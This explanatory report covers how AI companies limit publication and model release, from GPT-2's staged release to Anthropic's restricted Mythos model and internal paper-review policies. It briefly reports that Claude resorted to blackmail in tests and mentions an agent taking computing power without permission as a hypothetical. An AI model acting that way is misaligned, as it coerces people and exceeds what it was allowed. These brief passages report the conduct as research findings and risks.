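# How AI companies limit what they publish, share and research

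## What can an AI company hold back, and at what stage?

A publication constraint is any limit a company sets on what others learn or obtain from its AI work. The limit can apply to a paper, a trained model or the research itself. The constraints with the widest effects come from companies that build frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. These companies include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

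AI researchers traditionally shared their work openly. A researcher who found a better technique wrote a short conference paper and uploaded the code, often with the trained model, so that others could check the result and build on it. Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford dissertation on attempts to change that habit, describes advanced AI systems spreading around the world as by-products of ordinary science. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, charted releases from 2018 to 2022 and found that large companies increasingly closed off their most powerful systems after 2019. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, note that by 2023 Anthropic said it rarely published work on capabilities, because it did not want to speed up the field.

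### The parts of an AI system, and what each reveals

A model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written instructions. It contains a network of simple processing units, and its weights are the billions of numbers that set the strengths of the connections between them. Training adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it.

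Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the first and usually the larger, a model learns to predict a very large body of data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts. Post-training then refines the model, for example by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. A training method is a procedure for some part of this process, such as choosing the data or adjusting the weights.

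Most people use an online service and never handle any of these parts. The service is either a chat page or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The weights stay on the company's servers.

Outsiders who obtain a model's weights get everything the model can do, but not the training data or the code that produced it. A written training method contains no finished model, but a rival with enough chips can use it to build one. Outsiders see very little of pretraining itself. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that companies rarely share figures for pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before post-training begins. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss curve in reply to OpenAI, which had released its own a month earlier.

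When a company offers a model as a service, users see its answers but not how it produces them. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as a system that turns input text into output text by a hidden procedure, which may involve several models and processing before and after them. Even so, researchers worked out the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models by querying them through the API, and a rival can train its own model on a stronger model's answers, a technique known as distillation.

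### Four decisions

A company with a promising idea decides, roughly in this order, whether to pursue the research, whether to train a model with the result, who can use that model, and what to publish about it.

Anthropic's announcements of late 2026 cover all of them. The company decided to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for capabilities research, meaning research intended to improve models' abilities, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. This postpones research but does not forbid any. The company also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. It held back some newer models from general release, meaning release to any paying or registered user, but it published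 the loss curve. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), presented the company's voluntary steps as a start on rules he would like legislators to adopt.

If a company refuses early in this sequence, it doesn't have to make the later decisions. A company that never pursues a method has no model to train with it, no users to vet and no paper to write. A company that trains a model and then keeps it from the public still has to protect the weights from theft and decide about internal deployment, the use of the model by its own staff. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies internally deployed systems as the ones the public and policymakers know least about.

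Timing also matters because a company cannot take back what others have already read or downloaded. Wasil and colleagues point out that it can still publish later what it withholds now.

The drawback of an early refusal is that outsiders can hardly see it. Users notice when a company restricts a model already on sale, and people at least know a model exists when a company announces it but declines to release it. A delay in training leaves much less public evidence. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary on Anthropic's announcement, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. It does acknowledge one piece of supporting evidence, that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to prospective investors, in a filing where a false statement carries legal risk. A line of research that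 a company drops after a meeting may leave no public trace.

### A copy or a service

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) distinguishes two ways of sharing a model, and much of the argument about access depends on this distinction. A company can share a model as information, by handing over a file that people can inspect, copy and pass on, or as a tool, by running it as a service that people can use without having the file. Shevlane compares the service to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. Laboratories that print DNA to order work in a similar way, since they screen each order and keep the machine.

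Shevlane calls the controlled service "structured access", and it needs two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around the use controls by altering the model or building their own version. A downloadable model can have use controls too, but anyone able to retrain it can remove them.

Shevlane argues that sharing some information and keeping back the dangerous part works for facts. A hospital, for example, can release one item from a medical record and keep the rest private. Technical know-how is harder to divide because the same knowledge serves good and bad uses, so a user either knows too little to use the technology at all or knows enough to use it for anything. His example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot that often produced offensive text. Its developers released the model without the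 last piece of code needed to generate replies. Users couldn't generate any replies without that code, but those who found a substitute online had full use of the model.

When a company offers a model as a service, users can still copy part of its ability through its answers, a technique called distillation, so Shevlane suggests quotas on queries. A more political objection is that structured access concentrates power in the companies that run the servers, which also have services to sell. Shevlane replies that a free download lets each person use a model but gives them no say over how anyone else uses it, and that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. This would require those bodies to take on the job, which was still a proposal in his account.

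### From fully closed to fully open

Solaiman describes a gradient of six steps from total secrecy to complete openness. The example for downloadable access below is newer than her paper.

| Step | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Read whatever the developer chooses to announce | Gopher, a language model from DeepMind |
| Staged release | Use weaker versions first and stronger ones later | GPT-2, from OpenAI |
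| Hosted access | Type requests into the developer's own site or app | Midjourney, an image generator |
| API access | Send requests from their own software | GPT-3, from OpenAI |
| Downloadable | Run and alter the model on their own machines | DeepSeek R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek |
| Fully open | Study and reuse the training data and code as well | GPT-J, from the research collective EleutherAI |

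Staged release, which OpenAI used for GPT-2 in 2019, differs from the other steps because it is a timetable and can end anywhere on the scale. A similar scale in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves out staged release and divides API access in two, according to whether users can only send requests or can also fine-tune the model (train it further for their own purposes). Solaiman counts BLOOM, a language model that more than 1,000 researchers built together, as fully open, while the newer scale puts it one step short of that because its licence restricts use.

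Most of what people call open-source AI is at the downloadable step. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) uses the more exact term "open-weight model" for a model whose weights anyone can download but whose training data and training pipeline stay private.

Companies can also choose who gets access at a given stage. Trusted access means giving a model, or a less restricted version of it, only to vetted organisations. This is easier to enforce on a hosted service, where the company can close an account, than with downloads, which recipients can pass on. Such limits can fail, as in 2022, when Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before a planned release of the weights, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

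A model's place on the scale also doesn't determine who can use it in practice. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) separates release from access, which also depends on computing hardware, technical skill and whether the model is useful for the task. The largest open-weight models need so much hardware that Tse and colleagues expect the danger of misuse at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced attackers.

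### One training method, four choices

A hypothetical example shows what is at stake in each decision. Suppose a company's researchers, working with small models, see signs that a new pretraining method would cut the cost of training by a third, so the same budget would buy 50% more training. Models trained with it would also be better at finding software flaws, which would help both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them.

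The company could drop the idea at once. Rivals would then learn nothing from it, not even that such a method might exist, although one of them might find it independently. Attackers would gain no new tool. Independent scientists would lose the chance to study the method and would not know that they had lost it. The company could not easily keep the saving and leave out the flaw-finding, because it would have to pursue the research to learn whether the two can be separated.

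A company could instead finish the research but not train a large model. Attackers would have no powerful model to steal or misuse, and rivals would have none of its answers to train on. But the method would still exist in code, notes and people's memories. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* lists ways such knowledge spreads between competitors, including spying, company blog posts and conversations at San Francisco house parties. A paper on the small experiments would help scientists but also give rivals a method the company had chosen not to use.

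If the company trains the model but lets only its own staff use it, rivals and scientists can't examine it, and attackers would have to steal it. Trusted access for organisations that maintain important software would let them use the model's flaw-finding for defence, but scientists would depend on the company to admit them. If the company released the model generally through a service, attackers could try to misuse it, but the company could refuse requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. Rivals could collect the model's answers and copy some of its skill, but they couldn't learn the cheaper training method from those answers. Scientists could test the model's behaviour, but they wouldn't know how much of it came from the model and how much from the filters around it.

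Publishing the weights would remove most of those barriers. Scientists could look inside the model, and attackers could strip out its safeguards where the company can't monitor them. Rivals could build on the model, but they still wouldn't know how it was trained. Even if the company kept the weights private, open-weight models might soon match the model's abilities, since the best of them trail closed models by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

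Finally, the company can limit what it puts in the paper. A full account of the method would give every rival the saving. Few attackers could use the method directly, because building a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but some might later get hold of a less guarded model that a rival had trained with it. Scientists could repeat the work at a small scale and check the claims. The company could instead report the model's test scores and leave out the method. Scientists could not then reproduce the results, and rivals and attackers would still know that such a model was possible.

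Whatever it held back, the company would probably give one or more of three reasons. The first is misuse, since someone could use the model or method to do harm, such as breaking into computer systems. The second is racing, the worry that each disclosure or release pushes competitors to hurry and neglect safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warns of such a commercially driven "race to the bottom". The third is commercial advantage, since a cheaper way to train models is worth more to a company whose rivals don't have it.

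## How do companies decide which papers and technical details to publish?

Large AI companies usually review a paper internally before its authors may submit it to a conference or post it online, and several have made this review stricter since 2023. Few publish their rules, so much of what outsiders know comes from employees who spoke anonymously to journalists.

### Google: products first, papers later

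In 2017 Google researchers published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, a network design that lets a model weigh each word of a text against the others. Anyone could use the idea, and OpenAI built ChatGPT on it (the "T" stands for transformer).

In early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, Google began letting researchers publish AI papers only after the company had had a chance to use the findings in its products, according to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, which draws on Washington Post reporting. Google made the change partly because it worried that its own papers had helped OpenAI develop ChatGPT. The rule delays papers but doesn't forbid them, so rivals can still copy a method once it is published, though by then Google may already have a product that uses it.

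Google DeepMind went further. The Financial Times reported its new rules in April 2025, citing seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Authors faced tougher vetting and had to persuade several staff members before they could publish. Papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) had to wait six months if the company considered them "strategic".

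According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, another account of the Financial Times' findings, the papers DeepMind never published included some with sensitive details about Gemini, Google's main family of models, and some in which Gemini compared badly with its competitors. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that DeepMind also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. One such paper described a vulnerability in ChatGPT, and the reported worry was that publishing it would look hostile. A person close to DeepMind disputed this, telling the Financial Times that the company regularly publishes security flaws once the affected developer has had time to fix them.

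The embargo and the reported refusals serve different purposes. A six-month wait keeps a new technique from rivals while it is most valuable. Holding back a paper that shows Gemini doing badly on some test mainly protects the product's reputation, since the paper contains no technique to copy. It also keeps the result from customers and scientists who would have wanted it.

DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*), but it did not deny that the rules had changed.

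One anonymous researcher told the Financial Times that a ban on publishing is "a career killer", and ITdaily reports that some left DeepMind over it. Figures from the data company Zeki, which Nolan published in August 2026, are consistent with that but don't establish it. In the second quarter of 2023 DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, and by the third quarter of 2026 that had fallen to about two. Zeki's founder noted that the decline coincided with the tighter rules. But the five current and former employees who spoke to Nolan about the recent departures mostly cited rivals' pay offers, shares in companies about to go public, low morale and frustration at Google's place in the race. A quarter of those who left in the previous year went to Anthropic, which also keeps much of its research private, so freedom to publish can't have drawn most of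 them there.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, released with the model in March 2023, gave the model's scores on many tests but left out its size, the hardware and computing power behind it, the make-up of its training data and the training method. OpenAI cited competition and the safety implications of large models as its reasons. It also said it planned to share more details with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

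Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that the company had been wrong to share its research so openly in the past. According to Fox Business, he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, to be so powerful that giving it away would make no sense. He also told The Verge that competition was a bigger reason than safety for withholding details about GPT-4 at the time, though he expected safety to become the bigger reason later.

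Concerns about competition and misuse justify the same omissions, so a reader of the report can't tell how much each one mattered. But they lead to different behaviour later. A company worried mainly about competition can publish a method once its rivals have something better. A company worried mainly about misuse should be willing to show the method to trusted safety researchers earlier, but keep it from the public for as long as it remains dangerous.

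In 2023, Anthropic gave only a safety reason for rarely publishing capabilities research, which was to avoid speeding up the field. It divided its other work into methods that make models more helpful and honest, and studies of whether such methods really work. Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder, then explained that the company considers no area of research automatically safe to publish. It weighs each release's expected safety benefit against the risk of speeding up capabilities, and formally reviews difficult cases. He declined to list what the company regards as safe because he thought discussing that publicly in detail would be irresponsible.

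Companies weigh cases one by one because safety research often turns out to improve capabilities. In 2023 a Stanford group published Hyena, a network design meant to handle longer texts than a transformer can, with much less computation. The group credited progress in interpretability, the study of how networks work inside, and cited several results that Anthropic researchers had helped publish. An older example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. Safety researchers developed it to make models follow human wishes, and it also helped turn language models into products people would pay for.

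Anthropic's rule also benefits its business, because competitors don't have the methods it withholds to avoid speeding up the field.

In 2025, Meta began requiring its Fundamental AI Research lab to put its work through an additional review before publishing it, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in Huang and Weinberg's *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir*. Some staff saw this as a limit on their scientific freedom. Yann LeCun, the lab's best-known scientist, considered stepping down that September, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules*. In November he told colleagues that he would leave at the end of the year to start a company, Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025) reported. Besides the publication dispute, he disagreed with Meta over the industry's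 reliance on large language models, and The Decoder links his thoughts of leaving partly to Meta's choice of another researcher as chief scientist of its superintelligence labs.

### What an internal review looks like

None of these accounts describes how a review works inside a company. The fullest public example is the *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), which staff had to follow at Conjecture, a much smaller AI safety start-up in London. An information hazard is a risk that comes from spreading true information. The policy covers only information that could speed up progress towards AGI, and it explicitly excludes anything that would merely embarrass the company.

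Within that limit, Conjecture's policy is strict. Code or theory that makes training faster counts as hazardous. So does letting outsiders learn that the company is interested in a training technique someone else has already published, because its interest would draw attention to the technique.

Every project is secret, private or public. Only people on a written list may know about a secret project. A private project is open to certain groups, such as the whole company or researchers elsewhere who work on AI safety. Anyone may know about a public project. The chief executive is the "infohazard coordinator" and has access to everything.

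Companies keep the lists short because each added person makes a leak more likely. If each of 30 people independently has a 95% chance of keeping a secret, the chance that all of them keep it is about 21% (0.95^30). Secrets are harder to keep in large companies. Wasil and colleagues calculate a 92% chance that at least one of 500 people leaks something, even if each is 99.5% reliable.

### One result under review

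Suppose researchers at a company with Conjecture's rules find the hypothetical pretraining method from the previous section, which cuts the cost of training by a third.

The project's leader and the coordinator first settle what the project covers, what is already in writing, who knows about it and who needs to know. Any project that could conceivably improve AI capabilities starts as secret. If a researcher asks for secrecy and the coordinator wants to refuse, the coordinator has to make the case against it.

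Next, the team writes an access document. It names, for example, four researchers and the coordinator, and lists any facts they may share more widely. The team moves its notes into a restricted folder and discusses the work aloud where possible instead of in messages. Members may tell colleagues only that they are working on something secret. If someone asks directly, they should admit that a secrecy policy exists and explain why it exists.

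After a month, the team wants help from an engineer. One member proposes an engineer to the project leader, who agrees, and the other members can then object. The coordinator settles any objection and can veto a choice that everyone else supports.

If two of the researchers later want to publish, all the members and the coordinator must first agree to move the project from secret to private. To make it public, all the members must agree again, and a strong majority of trusted people outside the company must approve. This method would almost certainly not be approved for publication, because the policy lists new techniques for faster training as a hazard. If one of the researchers tells a friend at another company anyway, the coordinator decides whether the leak was deliberate, and a deliberate leak means dismissal.

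The policy has some weak points. Since every member has a veto, a secret becomes harder to release as more people learn it, even if it has become less dangerous. The outside advisers can't judge a paper without learning what is in it. The chief executive decides most disputes, although the policy specifies who judges the chief executive in case of a leak and allows for outside review.

Wasil and colleagues propose involving more people in the decision. Their review board would have at least one member from each of a company's technical safety, governance and security teams. Members would read abstracts first and approve most papers at that stage. They would read the whole paper on the cheaper training method, perhaps within two weeks, and recommend publishing it, withholding it or publishing it with details removed. Wasil and colleagues let each company decide whether the board's recommendation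 is binding. They also note that members might fear retaliation if they oppose a paper their bosses want to publish.

The researchers would fill in a questionnaire for the board about how the work might speed up a race between developers, how much it would help the least careful of them, and whether sharing it with a few selected people would bring most of the benefit. In one exercise, they would imagine that the release led to a catastrophe, for example one that killed 1,000 people, and write down how it might have happened. If the story is at all plausible, the company should consider another way of releasing the work.

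If the board advised against publication, the authors could still protect their claim to the discovery by putting the paper in an encrypted archive with a time stamp and a note on why they had held it back. They would publish it once another team had published something similar. Robert Hooke did much the same in the seventeenth century, when he published his law of springs as an anagram. The drawbacks are that the authors would probably have to share the credit with the second team, and someone would have to decide when two findings are similar enough.

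The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, makes six recommendations in *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021). Research leaders should review possible consequences while a project is still an idea, and praise researchers who point out risks. Authors should state what their paper adds, how much computing power it took and what harm might follow, and make discussing possible harm a normal part of research. Conferences and journals should check that authors have thought about consequences, and set up a separate panel to judge risky papers. For the cheaper training method, that panel might suggest removing some details or giving the code only to vetted people.

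It also warns against relying on authors' descriptions of the risks, since authors who expect a refusal will play the risks down. Wasil and colleagues' questionnaire has this problem because the researchers complete it themselves.

All three sets of rules would probably slow or stop publication of the training method, and so would DeepMind's reported embargo, for commercial reasons. They would differ more if the team instead found that the company's chatbot gives wrong medical advice more often than a competitor's. Conjecture's policy would give no reason to keep this secret, because the finding doesn't help anyone train a stronger model. The board that Wasil and colleagues describe could hesitate, because they want it to consider the company's commercial interests as well as catastrophic risk. If the Financial Times report is right, DeepMind's staff might never get permission to publish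 the finding.

The Partnership on AI acknowledges that outsiders find it hard to tell a genuine safety concern from an attempt to protect valuable technology. It suggests that authors might have to report any changes their employer made to a paper, but admits it doesn't know how anyone would enforce this. Readers would still not learn about papers that were never published.

### Safety research that stays inside companies

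The case for withholding is weakest for safety research, since everyone gains if all developers know how to make models safer. Companies still withhold some of it, but how much is uncertain. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work was unpublished. Others have spoken anonymously. A former OpenAI policy researcher said papers needed a growing number of approvals, and that a paper about a problem was much harder to publish if it offered no solution. Another former OpenAI employee said the company's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems far more capable than people, was mostly free to publish. Two Anthropic researchers, who spoke in late 2023 and in 2025, said the company leans towards publishing safety work but doesn't publish all of it.

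Published papers also provide indirect evidence that companies withhold some research. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) sorted more than 9,000 papers on generative AI from five large companies and six American universities, and found only four on moderating and filtering models' answers. Companies that run chatbots filter what users can get from them and have good reason to study whether the filters work, so they probably know much more than is in those four papers.

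Companies may leave much of their research unpublished for ordinary reasons. Writing a paper takes weeks that a researcher could spend on the next experiment, and many results are too minor to write up. Some findings would also be dangerous to publish. A full list of ways to prompt a model into ignoring its safeguards would help attackers, and sometimes even the title of such a paper would be enough to help them.

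Other motives are commercial. A company that publishes its models' bad behaviour may damage its reputation. When Anthropic reported in 2025 that its Claude model had resorted to blackmail in tests, some news stories treated this as a problem specific to Claude. Strauss and colleagues add that companies may avoid publicising findings that could hurt sales or invite regulation, and that detailed records of what their products do can become evidence in lawsuits.

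A company may also keep safety methods to itself because they help it win customers. Sandhaus and colleagues found in 2025 that self-driving car companies were reluctant to share crash data partly because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. Business customers of AI companies pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes in their own work, but they have little reason to pay extra for a lower chance of a global disaster, which would affect them whichever supplier they chose. Companies are therefore most tempted to withhold methods that reduce both costly mistakes and the risk of disaster. For example, a technique that stops an AI agent from taking computing power without permission saves a customer money and also guards against a much more dangerous kind of misbehaviour.

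Anthropic's leaders have said publicly that they don't want to hoard research. Its president, Daniela Amodei, said on a podcast that the company publishes its safety research, and Olah has said that it plans to share its safety work with the world. These are statements of intent, and they are in tension with his account that the company weighs publication case by case and can decide against publishing any particular paper.

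Companies could also share safety research privately with each other. The argument is that a safeguard kept secret by one company doesn't protect people who use another company's models. Sharing it privately would help other companies without revealing its weaknesses to attackers, and would spare the company that developed it bad publicity. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a developer who finds dangerous behaviour in a model could warn a small group of vetted developers, as airlines and computer security teams already warn each other about threats. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI companies, has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members. Its full text isn't public, so outsiders can't see what members must share or what happens if they don't.

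Private sharing works well for a new method of attack, where every company wants the fix and none wants the details to spread, but badly for a finding that would embarrass the whole industry, since all the companies in the group would have the same reason to keep quiet. It also leaves out academics and small developers, who might spot errors or build on the work. University researchers who get access through a partnership often need the company's approval before they publish, according to Strauss and colleagues.

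### What counts of papers can show

Counting what companies publish is a simpler way to look for growing secrecy. Strauss and colleagues counted papers from January 2020 to March 2025 and credited each institution by its share of the authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four added half a paper to OpenAI's total.

| Institution | Papers, by share of authors | Average citations per paper |
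|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 72 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 32 |
| Meta | 64 | 196 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 278 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 131 |
| All five companies | 1,527 | 78 |
| Six universities | 3,578 | 22 |

These totals are approximate, and an appendix to the same paper gives 1,272 for the companies and 3,140 for the universities. On either count, the universities published well over twice as many papers, but other researchers cited the companies' papers far more often. So when a company like OpenAI stops publishing, the field loses few papers, but they include some of its most influential.

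Publications fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. Strauss and colleagues suggest that competition and the lab's shift towards building Gemini may be among the reasons. DeepMind's research and engineering staff grew by about 27% a year over roughly the same period, according to Nolan, so papers per person fell even faster. But many of those people build products and may never have expected to write papers. The same data also show notable declines at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which have no chatbot business to protect. Some of the fall may therefore come from how the database collects papers, or from something else that affected both companies and universities.

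The coverage is uneven too. The main database contained no Anthropic papers, so Strauss and colleagues collected Anthropic's and OpenAI's work from the companies' websites and counted research blog posts as well. They did not do this for Meta, so its total is probably too low. They found papers by searching titles and abstracts for terms such as "language model" and "transformer", which would miss relevant work that used other words. Their data stop in March 2025, just before the Financial Times reported DeepMind's rules.

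Even a complete count of published papers would show little about what companies leave out of them. A report that omits a model's size, data and training method would count the same as the transformer paper, which described its method well enough for others to rebuild it. The count also wouldn't show whether a paper is missing because managers refused it or because nobody had time to write it. To show that, a company would have to publish how many papers its staff submitted for review each year, how many it approved, delayed or refused, and why. It could do so without revealing anything about the research itself.

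## How do companies limit the models they share?

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, and released only the smallest of its four versions. The company feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or fill social media with abuse. It released the rest in stages over the next nine months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains what OpenAI did between the stages and why it eventually released all four versions.

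| Size, in weights | Released | What OpenAI published alongside |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February 2019 | A description of GPT-2 |
| 355 million | May 2019 | Sample texts from all four versions, to help others build detectors |
| 774 million | August 2019 | The first version of its report on the release |
| 1.5 billion | November 2019 | An updated report and the code of a detector |

Between stages of GPT-2's release, OpenAI's staff watched websites and anonymous forums where people had spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. They saw people talking about misusing the model but found no sign that anyone was doing it. The talk had declined by mid-May, and the participants seemed to know little about how such models work. OpenAI attributed their interest to press coverage of its original announcement, so its warning may have attracted some of the people it was worried about.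 OpenAI also acknowledged that state-backed groups, the most capable potential attackers, are hard to observe this way.

Four research groups studied the larger versions in partnership with OpenAI, some under a legal agreement that ruled out commercial use. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain gave the model the opening of a New York Times article, had it write the rest 20 times and picked the three or four most readable results. Readers found the 355-million version's articles credible about 66% of the time. The two larger versions scored around 75%, which was statistically similar to real articles. In a second test, the researchers stopped picking the best results, because someone producing disinformation at scale wouldn't have time to. The two largest versions differed less from each other than the 355-million and 774-million versions did. After August, OpenAI was therefore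 holding back a model only slightly more convincing than one it had already released.

The tests of detection were less reassuring. A simple program that compared word frequencies could tell the writing of GPT-2's smallest version from human writing with 88% accuracy, but its accuracy was only 74% for the largest version. Guessing would score 50%. A stronger detector, which OpenAI made by retraining another language model, reached about 95% on the largest version. But anyone with the weights can retrain GPT-2 too, which makes its writing harder to recognise. In one test, detection accuracy fell to 76% after OpenAI trained GPT-2 further on Amazon reviews. The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism trained GPT-2 further on extremist texts, which made an existing detector much less reliable.

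Meanwhile, Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, replicated GPT-2 and planned to publish his version, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Students at Brown University did publish a similar model, partly to show that outsiders could make one. OpenAI concluded that secrecy would no longer work, because it had already described the model and motivated people could reproduce it. It had also found minimal evidence of misuse and many useful applications, such as tools that complete code or correct grammar.

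Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, said in 2019 that she didn't think staged release had been particularly useful for work that was so easy to replicate, although it might set a precedent, according to The Decoder. Events mostly support her view. Two groups of students caught up before the staged release ended, and OpenAI saw no significant misuse at any stage, so nobody can tell whether the delay prevented any. In 2026, a company can expect others to take longer to catch up, because far fewer people can afford to train a frontier model.

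### The first Claude

In the summer of 2022, Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot Claude but held it back for further safety testing. The model was far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen, and he told TIME that he wanted to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. That race began after OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later.

TIME judged that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei suspected it was right but said it was "not totally clear-cut". OpenAI had been able to watch for the harm it feared from GPT-2 and adjust its timetable. Anthropic could control only its own launch, and a single competitor could still start a race.

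Many people who worried about AI risk also took the decision as a sign that Anthropic put safety ahead of money. That kind of reputation has commercial value because it helps with hiring. Amodei writes that many recruits joined the company because of a responsible practice.

### Choosing the users: Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but delayed its general release because of the risk of hacking. The model could find flaws in software and write exploits, code that uses such flaws to break into systems. According to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*, it was the first major language model since GPT-2 whose general release a company had delayed for fear of harm to society. In the model's system card, the document in which a company describes a model's tests and risks, Anthropic attributed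 the decision to a "large increase in capabilities", Gizmodo reported.

Anthropic gave the model to a small group of organisations through Project Glasswing. The first members included Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*. They could use it only for defence, to scan their own systems and fix flaws before anyone else learned of them. Anthropic chose the members with the aim of protecting the world's most critical software, and offered them up to $100 million in credits to use the model. A repair by one of these companies protects everyone who uses its products. Organisations outside the group, including many with fewer security staff, had to wait for the repairs to reach them.

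Anthropic said it planned to try new safeguards on its less powerful Opus models first, and to offer models as capable as Mythos to everyone once the safeguards worked well enough. Anthropic's Logan Graham said the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). An even smaller group had tried it earlier, and Graham said their feedback had been "overwhelmingly clear".

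According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a commentary hostile to Anthropic, members of a group on the chat service Discord got access to Mythos Preview on its first day despite the limit.

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but made none generally available until June. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October Amodei counted this delay among nine decisions that had hurt Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. Amodei wrote that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Another of the nine was turning away companies under Chinese control.

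OpenAI also vets the users of some specialised models. It offers GPT-5.4-Cyber to security specialists and GPT-Rosalind to life-science researchers. Both subjects have the difficulty that Shevlane described, because the knowledge a defender or drug researcher needs is also useful to an attacker. Checking users' identity and purpose avoids this problem without making the model less useful. The limit has no obvious end, however, because the danger comes from the subject rather than from an unfinished safeguard.

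A company can also release a model broadly but limit who can use some of its abilities. In September 2026 OpenAI said that its new model Astra had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company has said it will add safeguards, delay or stop. OpenAI still planned to release Astra broadly, but limited its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first.

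### Was Mythos dangerous enough to justify the limit?

Critics have long suspected AI companies of talking up a model's dangers to advertise how powerful it is. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, examined that suspicion in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by collecting the public evidence on Mythos's hacking abilities. It reached a much firmer conclusion about the model's ability to write exploits than about its ability to find flaws.

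To measure exploit writing, Epoch combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a likely range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on several tests and that its release had caused no catastrophe. Epoch found that the scores were close because some comparisons used an early version of Mythos, weaker than the one Glasswing members received, and some tests were too easy for both models to show a difference.

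*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a similarly significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. In one of these, Cooling Tower, a model has to work its way through a simulated computer network without help. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it.

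The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. At 21 large organisations, reports of serious flaws exceeded the 2025 average by 142% in April and 262% in May. But spending on the search also rose sharply, partly because of Anthropic's credits, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The start-up AISLE says some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos. Mythos found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily audited piece of software whose maintainers had already run other AI tools on the code. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos found problems better than the earlier tools.

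Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was more impressed. It judged Mythos to be as good as elite security researchers, although the model found no new kinds of flaw. Epoch suggests that Mythos's main advantage in finding flaws may be fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter, which saves time for the people who check the results.

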